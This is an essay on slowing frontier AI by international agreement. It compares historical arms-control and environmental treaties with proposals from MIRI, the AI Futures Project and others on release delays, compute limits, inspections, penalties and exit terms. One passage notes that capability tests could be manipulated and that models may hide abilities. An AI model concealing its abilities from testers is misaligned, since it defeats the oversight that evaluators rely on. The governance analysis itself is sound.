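Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes* calls the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty something of a farce because every member evaded at least its spirit, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concludes that the members honoured it. Both are partly right. Some navies built ships heavier than they admitted, and spies could easily miss the extra weight, but nobody secretly built extra battleships. Competition moved to cruisers, smaller warships that the treaty limited in size but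 not in number. The United States, Britain and Japan capped these as well in 1930.

Japan's leaders came to see their lower limit as a symbol of Western dominance and an obstacle to empire. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and its delegates later walked out of talks on a successor treaty when Britain and the United States refused it parity. The threat of a new arms race did not deter Japan, partly because the American navy had not built up to its own limit and American voters opposed rearmament.

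Greece and Turkey had such different fleets and coasts that limiting their navies by ratio made no sense. In 1930 each instead promised to give the other six months' notice before ordering or starting to build a new warship. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Turkey and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1931, which the Soviet Union abandoned in 1945. Registering AI models before release would give rivals the same kind of warning.

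### Nuclear tests, 1958–61 and since 1963

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without signing an agreement, while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each relied on its own seismometers and air samples to detect a large explosion, and the only penalty for testing was that the others would test too. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

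The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested a bomb two days later. By the end of October it had exploded the largest bomb ever made. It had evidently prepared during the moratorium, while the United States could manage only underground tests that September and did not begin a full series of atmospheric tests until the following April. A ban that allows preparation favours whoever is readiest to end it, and a delay of AI releases would have the same weakness, although rivals with finished models could respond within days.

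In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. Allowing underground tests avoided a dispute over inspections. A small underground test can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect seven suspicious tremors a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Each side could check the rest of the ban from outside the other's territory. A member may leave with three months' notice, and the treaty sets no penalty for a breach.

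The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and none of them has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, because neither had signed. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons research. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A delay of AI releases could similarly last for years while research continued out of public view.

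### The spread of nuclear weapons, since 1970

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The others promise never to acquire any. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material at declared sites, install cameras and compare the results with each country's accounts. They can't punish a breach, but the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. The main exporters of nuclear equipment also refuse to sell most of it to countries that reject inspections.

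In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq joined but hid a weapons programme until its defeat in 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that many members do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and that no other country has used the exit clause. The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the low number, because many countries preferred to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons.

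The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though it treats its members very unequally. The nuclear powers wanted to keep others out, and most other countries wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. Members meet every five years to review the treaty, and in 1995 they made it permanent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. But a country without nuclear weapons can still use nuclear power, whereas a country without frontier AI would lose its civilian uses as well as its military ones.

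### American and Russian arsenals, 1991–2026

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, and was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the logic behind New START was that each country already had enough weapons to threaten the other with destruction, so neither needed more to be secure.

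Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on a missile. So under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other's sites 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The two countries had made 328 inspections by 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. A country that caught the other cheating could complain to a joint commission or withdraw from the treaty.

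The inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. American officials then had to estimate Russia's warhead numbers. Their 2024 compliance report found that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the US and Russian presidents used in 2021. The treaty ended on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year without verification. Trump at first liked the idea, but as the treaty lapsed he called the treaty a bad deal and asked for a new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). His administration also insists that a new treaty include China, which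 could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2035, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* reports.

Some sceptics think such treaties mainly restrain the side that keeps its word. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents stop. The last three years of New START give this some support. But Russia's suspected excess over the treaty's limits was too small to matter much, and leaving early would have freed Russia to do more. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators that Russia could sprint ahead in adding warheads to its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

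### Ozone, since 1989

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members soon learned that the damage was worse than they had thought, and in 1990 they agreed to end production. A two-thirds majority of members can now speed up the cuts for any chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision binds all of them. Nearly every country has joined, and the protocol has removed 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

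The American company DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it was developing substitutes and faced the prospect of stricter rules at home. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes and prevent foreign rivals from selling the cheaper old product. Members of the Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a producer could not escape the limit by moving abroad. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that paid for new equipment.

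Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their production and trade of ozone-depleting substances every year. If a country misses its targets, a committee first helps it, and members can later suspend its trading rights under the treaty. Scientists also measure the air, which requires no inspectors. In 2018, about six years after the rise began, they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been increasing. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

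*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and help for poorer countries. It notes that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and brings more immediate competitive gains. AI companies also have no safer product they would rather sell than their newest model.

### Genes in bacteria, 1974–75

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant-DNA experiment, in which researchers join DNA from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria either new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. This was the only one of the six cases to limit research itself.

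The moratorium had no inspectors or legal penalties, but no one is known to have broken it. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and a scientist who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing the results.

The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

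Scientists could accept the moratorium because it was narrow, they expected to discuss it within months, and little money was at stake yet. More money was soon at stake, and in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the Institutes had not yet certified. AI companies would face much greater commercial pressure from the first day of a research halt.

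### Which conditions recur?

Six features might explain why these limits held. In the table, "few parties" means that few could break the limit in a way that mattered, and "substitutes" means other ways to get much of what the limit forbids. The last three rows apply the same tests to AI.

| Limit | Few parties | Visible violations | Substitutes | Gains for main producers | Trade penalties for outsiders | Terms for revision | How long it held |
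|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes | Cruisers, at first | Yes, until Japan wanted parity | Partly: curbs on warship exports | Yes | 14 years |
| Test moratorium | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | No | No | Under 3 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Underground tests | Yes | No | Yes | Since 1963 |
| NPT | Few suppliers, many members | Partly | Nuclear power, allies' protection | Yes | Partly: export controls | Yes | Since 1970 |
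| START and New START | Yes | Missiles yes, warheads no | Stored warheads | Yes | No | Yes | 15 years each |
| Montreal Protocol | Few producers, many members | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since 1989 |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Yes | Partly | Other experiments | Partly | No | Yes | 7 months, as planned |
| **AI release** | Yes, for now | Yes | Older models | Mostly no | Possible, but weak against open weights | None yet | – |
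| **AI adoption** | No | Mainly to a country's own regulators | Older tools, human labour | Mostly no | Weak | National laws only | – |
| **AI research** | Few for large training runs, many for small experiments | Partly for large runs, otherwise no | Safety research | No, unless they fear disaster | Possible, through chips | None yet | – |

Negotiators can write trade penalties and terms for revision into almost any agreement, but they have much less control over how visible a breach is or whether the main producers gain. Breaches of a limit on AI release would be easy to see, and few parties would be important to the agreement, but the producers would mostly lose. Limits on AI adoption do badly on nearly every test, so countries would probably have to impose them through their own laws.

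How long a limit lasts seems to depend most on whether the main producers gain from it. Japan left the naval system when its leaders decided they could do better outside it, and the United States let New START lapse partly because the treaty did not restrain China. Trade penalties are less essential, since only the Montreal Protocol had strong ones. But the Montreal Protocol was also the only case in which private companies could profit from moving production abroad, so in that respect it is the closest of these cases to AI release.

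### What about the limits that failed?

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Across 224 studies of treaties of all kinds, most treaties failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Successful cases alone also cannot show that a condition helped an agreement hold, because the failed agreements may have met it too.

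The years between the world wars offer a fairer test, because the same governments that limited battleships also tried to limit armies and air forces. They failed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the difference with a model in which one country may arm in secret. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the cheating country is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected punishment. S is the total value of the deal to both countries. The cheating country loses its share if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the other side's spies detect it first, which has probability τ. The discount factor δ weights the next period slightly less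 than this one.

Suppose each period is a month, δ is 0.99, S is 4, G is 12 and k is 0.02. If a secret effort has a 1% chance of success each month, spies need only a 1.5% monthly chance of noticing it. If its monthly chance of success is 5%, they need a 10% chance of noticing it. Battleships were slow to build and easy to see. A country could turn airliners into bombers much faster, and spies could hardly tell its plans from ordinary aviation.

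Inspectors could have told the difference, as they did in defeated Germany. But Britain feared that they would also discover how few weapons it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between openness and security has prevented most arms control. AI research has the same problem, because an inspector who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it. A release delay mostly avoids the problem because it needs little inspection.

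Governments can sometimes design inspections that check compliance while revealing fewer secrets. The United States devised a factory sensor for the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of legal ones. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

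The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear missiles in 1964 but reached a similar deal in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the better monitoring made possible by satellites that had arrived in between. However, a freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a large American lead, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up by 1972, so fairer terms may have mattered as much as better monitoring.

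*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, compares 24 military technologies. Countries could more easily agree to limit weapons that looked different from civilian equipment and had few other uses, such as long-range missiles. They reached almost no agreements on technologies that were both widespread and hard to distinguish from civilian ones, including drones and cyber weapons. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an AI chip is at least as versatile.

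Agreed limits can fail even when breaches are easy to see. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. Anyone could see a breach, but the United States abandoned the rule on the first day of its war with Japan because unrestricted attacks had become too useful. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a peacetime example. Finke reports that only 57 of its 194 members had submitted new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, and the United States has left twice.

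Strong inspections and harsh penalties are not enough to make limits hold. The Treaty of Versailles put Allied inspectors inside Germany after the First World War, yet it suffered far more violations than the naval treaties, which had no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributes the difference to the way the victors imposed the terms. The inspectors measured Germany's breaches quite accurately, but the penalty was to occupy German territory, which Britain increasingly thought too drastic to use.

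The failures therefore give stronger support for two of the conditions than the six successes could alone. Rivals rarely adopt limits when they cannot detect a breach, and the limits they do adopt rarely last if a main party would gain more by leaving than by staying.

### Is AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons?

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to the comparison. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology, AI is used throughout the economy. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Software is also easy to hide and changes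 quickly. Finally, experts still disagree about the dangers of AI, while Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do.

Other researchers in the review see chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium, a physical ingredient that governments can track. In one respect chips should be easier to control, because many countries have uranium but very few companies can make advanced chips.

Supporters of the comparison with nuclear weapons accept that it has limits. Hidden chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and a thief can copy a model's weights but not a bomb. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, while every bomb still needs a few kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

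American allies control most of the chip supply, so China may distrust any limit that relies on that supply. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because such failures show what a rival is likely to refuse.

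A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand nuclear warheads, which made deep cuts acceptable. Companies and armies, by contrast, can use almost every improvement in AI, at least until they fear losing control of it.

The sceptics are probably right about research, since control of chips helps only with the largest training runs. A release delay would be easier to check than New START, which needed inspectors to count the warheads on a missile. Control of chips adds little to such a delay, because the developer has already trained the model. The main obstacle is lost sales, and nuclear history offers little guidance on that. The Montreal Protocol is more relevant, but DuPont could make up its lost sales with a substitute, while a developer waiting to release its best model has only older ones to sell.

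## What would an agreement have to contain?

An agreement to slow AI has to settle which stage it limits, which models it covers, what starts and ends the slowdown, who joins, how members check each other's compliance, what the penalties are for a breach, who shares the benefits, and how a country can leave. Researchers have written several proposals detailed enough to compare on these points. All focus on training or research, so negotiators of a deployment slowdown could reuse some parts but would have to replace others.

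### Four written proposals

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models.

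MIRI would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by about three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal compute limit would produce a model as good as one that takes about 27 times as much compute today.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) describes a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China first declare their chips and pause training. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies publish their training methods so that everyone can see what the others are doing, although the project advises against publishing frontier model weights, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*,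 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says he and his colleagues give something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by the same group, offers four options for a government acting alone. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving models. The second would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps half goes to this today. The third would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research.

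The fourth option is a limit on each company's risk, which independent assessors would estimate. The project's example is a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. Three companies at that limit for a year and a half would together create about a 42% risk, which the project acknowledges is enormous. It proposes the limit only because, in the same example, it estimates a 75% risk at full speed.

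In June 2026 the blogger felipecalerof proposed limiting the total compute a company uses for research, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* By one estimate, final training runs use about a tenth of that compute, so a limit on single runs would not cover most of the work that improves methods. Each company would face a yearly cap, a tax that rises steeply as it approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single runs. A second tax, on deployment, would rise with a model's capability and slow the replacement of workers.

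| Part | MIRI draft | Plan A | US pacing options | Research-compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage limited | Training and some research | Training, under a rising ceiling | Research and internal use | Research and training, with a tax on adoption |
| What it covers | New runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | All frontier models | Frontier companies' compute, or models under nine months old | Companies with large research budgets; the most capable models |
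| What starts it | Entry into force | A US–China deal in the late 2020s | At the latest, AI that can do all software engineering | Signs of catastrophe, mass unemployment or runaway AI research |
| What ends it | A long record of success in AI safety | Proof that AI systems are safe to trust | A wider international deal, or China catching up | Enough preparation for the danger |
| Parties | United States and China, then others | United States and China, then others | United States | Any government able to act |
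| Main check | Inspectors at registered data centers | Audited data centers and published research | Auditors inside companies | Companies' own compute records |
| Main penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Loss of new data centers | American legal penalties | Taxes and legal penalties |
| Shared benefits | Members keep chips and existing models | AI access, data centers and a share of the wealth | More compute for customers | Tax revenue |
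| Exit | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | Destruction of chips added since the deal | A change in American law | Gradual easing of caps and taxes |

The 70% rule would probably speed up adoption, because companies would have more chips for serving customers and could lower their prices. The MIRI draft would have little effect on the spread of existing models. Of the three proposals, only the deployment tax is meant to slow adoption, and open-weight models limit how high it can go. If a closed model does a job for $3 and an open one does it equally well for $4, a tax of more than $1 would make the closed model more expensive, and customers would switch to the open one.

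### Choosing which models to cover

Compute is the most practical threshold for a training limit, because inspectors can calculate it before a run begins. The MIRI draft describes a limit on what models can do as preferable, but uses compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

A release delay can use a capability threshold, since the model already exists and testers can measure it. But developers could manipulate the tests. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping test questions private and training the model further on the tested skills to reveal any hidden abilities. Testers would also need access to unreleased models, which companies and governments regard as valuable secrets.

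A rule based on age, like the nine-month one, is simpler still. It needs no agreement on what makes a model dangerous, but it delays a harmless new model for as long as a dangerous one.

### What should start and end the slowdown?

An agreement that took effect immediately would reduce sales and hold back useful products before anyone had shown that the delay was necessary. felipecalerof argues that time is most useful just before dangerous abilities arrive, when researchers can study systems similar to the ones they fear. A short pause well before then would mostly delay the same events, and chips and methods that improved during the pause could speed up progress afterwards.

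The alternative is to wait for a trigger, such as a test result or a jump in unemployment. Governments may argue for months over whether it has happened, so felipecalerof suggests making some triggers automatic, though a bad measurement could then set one off. MIRI objects to waiting at all because developers might pass the danger point without noticing. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors have to police its use as well as the training of new models.

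Ending a slowdown has received much less attention than starting one. Finke distinguishes conditions that loosen a limit from conditions that end the agreement, and finds that none of the major treaties examined specifies what would count as achieving its goal. Each plausible condition for AI has a serious weakness.

| Condition for loosening or ending the limit | Does it track the real danger? (Finke) | Easy to check? (Finke) | Main cost |
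|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Yes | Developers can prepare to race on that day |
| No serious AI incidents | Partly | Yes | Quiet under the limit doesn't show what happens without it, and someone could stage an incident |
| A single worldwide AI project | Partly | Yes | It could become very powerful, and one country could block it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | Well | Partly | Governments may reject the experts' judgment |

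Finke recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening them. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. This arrangement is also sensible for a release delay, because five years of delayed models would give the organisation evidence on whether anyone had used the extra time.

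Supporters of a full halt would reject any fixed date. MIRI wants limits to last until safety researchers have a record of success over many years, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project answers, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, that treaties eventually collapse, so it is better to develop AI carefully while one is still in force. The project accepts that a halt is better for anyone who thinks an agreement can last and that more capable AI would do little to help safety research.

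A long agreement also leaves more time for cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead, so the AI Futures Project wants to finish within a decade or two. A release delay has no such deadline, because it already allows research and a project would gain nothing by doing that research in secret.

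### Parties, penalties and shared benefits

Two countries can negotiate faster, and each knows whom to blame, but every other country can ignore their agreement. An agreement among nearly two hundred countries would cover more developers but may take years to negotiate. To get the advantages of both, MIRI proposes giving control to a council that starts with the United States and China and admitting all other countries as ordinary members. Taiwan could accept the same rules without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

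A serious weakness of this design is that the council would have to approve every surprise inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would then have to rely on their own spies, the last of the six layers of checks that researchers have proposed. A better rule might let either country demand a few inspections a year without the other's consent.

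Penalties have to grow with the gain from cheating. National fines can do this for companies. Between countries, the mildest penalty is for the other side to stop complying, which is easy to arrange but ends the agreement. Trade sanctions keep the agreement in place but also hurt the country that imposes them. The MIRI draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers as a last resort, and its members would promise in advance not to retaliate, though a country that was attacked might break that promise. Force may look proportionate to a country that believes superintelligence would kill everyone, but it would be absurd as a penalty for selling a model three months early.

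Plan A would enforce the deal mainly by threatening each country's computers. New American data centers would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them if the deal failed. The owners would presumably destroy the chips first. Each country could also hold a code that the other's new chips need to keep working. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that other host countries would also work, and admits that even this arrangement could lead to a world war. It is hard to imagine the US Congress approving it.

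Countries without frontier developers need a reason to join. MIRI would let members buy chips under supervision and deny them to everyone else. That is a strong incentive, but it looks a lot like coercion. Plan A offers access to the models and a share of the wealth they create. Under a release delay, the most useful benefit to offer is probably early access for other countries' hospitals, banks and security teams, although wider access makes leaks and distillation more likely.

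### How can a country leave?

A country will hesitate to sign an agreement it cannot leave, but members can rely less on an agreement that is easy to leave. Under the MIRI draft, a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Other members could still attack its AI projects afterwards. These terms would discourage countries from leaving, but they would probably also discourage them from joining.

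Finke prefers to let members withdraw on four months' notice, a shorter period than in most treaties, because an outsider might suddenly start to catch up and members would need to be free in time to respond. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data center in about four months. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would drop the right to withdraw altogether.

Whatever the notice period, unused compute accumulates under a training limit. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that are a year from superintelligence when they agree to stop. If the deal fails four years later, they are perhaps a month away, because they have so many more chips. Under a release delay, developers accumulate finished models instead. That backlog is easier to deal with, because the parties can shorten the delay gradually before it ends.

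Suppose the delay is twelve months and research adds 14 points a year to the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the delay ended overnight, the public would get 14 points of progress at once. If it instead fell by one month every two months, the best public model would gain 21 points a year and catch up with the developers' best model after two years. A country that gave a year's notice before leaving could cut its delay by one month every month, so its best public model would gain 28 points during that year. If a country left without notice, its public would still get the 14 points at once.

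### A twelve-month release delay, worked through

Suppose the United States and China agree to enforce such a delay for five years, starting January 1, 2028. It covers any model that scores higher on the index than the best one on public sale. Developers may not sell access to a covered model, publish its weights or sell its work as a service until twelve months after they register it. Research, training and internal use remain unrestricted. The threshold rises whenever a better model goes on sale, since otherwise a small company might have to wait a year to release something weaker than its rivals' existing products.

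| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2028 | Developer | Finishes a model, registers it and deposits its hash, the code that identifies the file |
| By April 1, 2028 | Government testers | Measure the model and decide whether the delay applies |
| April to September 2028 | Approved security teams | Use the model to find and repair flaws in important software |
| October 2028 to February 2029 | Regulators and large users | Test it in hospitals, banks and schools, and write rules for its use |
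| March 1, 2029 | Developer | May release the model |

Congress would have to pass a law requiring American companies to wait, which would also remove most of their antitrust risk. The law should forbid cloud companies from hosting unregistered frontier models for customers. China could add the delay to its existing registration of public AI services, but it would need a new rule for weights its companies publish abroad. The two governments would exchange lists of registered models, and each could buy the other's products to check them.

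The fine has to exceed what a company can earn by cheating. If a new model brings in an extra $1 billion a month, releasing it a year early is worth $12 billion. With a 90% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed about $13 billion. Few regulators impose fines that large, so the power to take the model off the market may matter more, though that power is useless once a company has published the weights.

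The public would get no covered models throughout 2028. From 2029, new ones would arrive about 14 points behind the developers' best. Like any fixed delay, this would give security teams more time with each model, but public progress would then be no slower than before.

Suppose a French company, which neither government can bind, publishes a strong open-weight model. Whether this matters depends on how far the company is behind the American and Chinese developers. If it is nine months behind, its model passes the threshold in October 2028, and the delay protects the public from those abilities for nine months rather than twelve. If it is eighteen months behind, customers can already buy something better by the time its model reaches the original threshold. The delay is effective until the agreed period ends or the best developer outside the agreement catches up, whichever comes first.

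MIRI guessed in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped advancing, the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up. If that is roughly right, a twelve-month delay could work even if a country such as France didn't join. But the delay would attract engineers and investors to any country outside the agreement. To limit this, the rule should also cover the foreign subsidiaries of American and Chinese companies and the data centers they rent abroad.

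If a French company published the weights of a model above the threshold, nobody could recall them. The United States and China could refuse to let their cloud companies host the model, which would slow its use by ordinary businesses but not by criminals with their own chips. They could also restrict the company's supply of new chips, which would hinder its next model. Or they could raise the threshold to the French model's score and let their own companies release models up to that level. That seems fair, since holding back an equally capable model would protect nobody, but it gives impatient American companies a reason to help a foreign developer publish a model above the threshold. Offering France early access and a say over the rules beforehand would be much easier than any of these responses.

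### What changes if internal use is limited too?

Suppose the two countries add a rule that developers may not use a new model for capability research during the same twelve months. Staff and customers would then get it on the same day. This would slow research, because developers would be using year-old models to help build new ones. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 11 of the 29 points a year that Anthropic had recently been gaining. If older models helped only half as much, the pace would fall to between 23 and 24 points a year. The gap between Anthropic and the public would shrink by the same amount, because under a twelve-month delay that gap equals one year of progress.

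The length of the internal wait also affects whether a developer's staff or its customers use a model first. The AI Futures Project favors its nine-month rule partly because customers would usually have a model before it helped to build the next one, so outsiders could find its faults in time. If release were delayed by twelve months, the same rule would let staff use the model three months before the public. For customers to have it first, the internal wait has to be longer than the release delay.

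Checking becomes much harder because inspectors would have to tell capability research from safety research inside the company. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code of their safety research. A company that improved its models under the guise of safety research would then have to share the improvement with its rivals. This requirement would work better among American companies than between governments, because the United States would be publishing research that China could use.

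An agreement could start with the release delay and add the limit on internal use after a trial of the inspections. Until then, it would not restrict internal use, which is the most dangerous use of new models.

### Domestic law, a deal with China, or control of chips?

Plan A starts with a US–China deal, but Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now tells 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He accepts the criticism that Plan A concedes too much by assuming Americans would want limits only if China had them too. Domestic law doesn't require foreign inspectors, and officials would learn how to run a slowdown before they had to negotiate one.

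The United States could slow research on its own for about a year. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could delay releases on its own for only about three months before open-weight Chinese models caught up on general tasks and customers started to leave.

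Making a deal with China first would avoid that loss, but both governments would have to want it at the same time. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders think their position will improve with time. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A attracts China with exactly the concessions the US government would refuse, such as access to American methods and time to catch up. China would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman is right that good inspections can't settle who should lead. A release delay has one advantage here, because it doesn't require either country to publish its methods or stop its research. The two countries would still have to agree on who tests the models and who sets the threshold.

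The third route is a coalition of the countries that control the chip supply, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. It could deny chips to any country that allowed early releases, so it is the best way to influence a third-country developer. But it works slowly, because chips already sold keep running, and it encourages China to build its own supply. Smuggling is also a problem because, as Kokotajlo points out, China cannot prove that it is keeping a later agreement if it doesn't know where its smuggled chips are. He thinks the export controls should be either properly enforced or abolished.

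The most practical way to delay releases is probably an American law whose terms depend on what China does. It could require a three-month wait at first, which would grow to twelve months once China adopted an equivalent rule, including for published weights, and shrink again if China dropped it. Members of the chip coalition could join in exchange for early access. Meanwhile, governments could pay for research on inspections, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes, so that a limit on internal use would be possible later.
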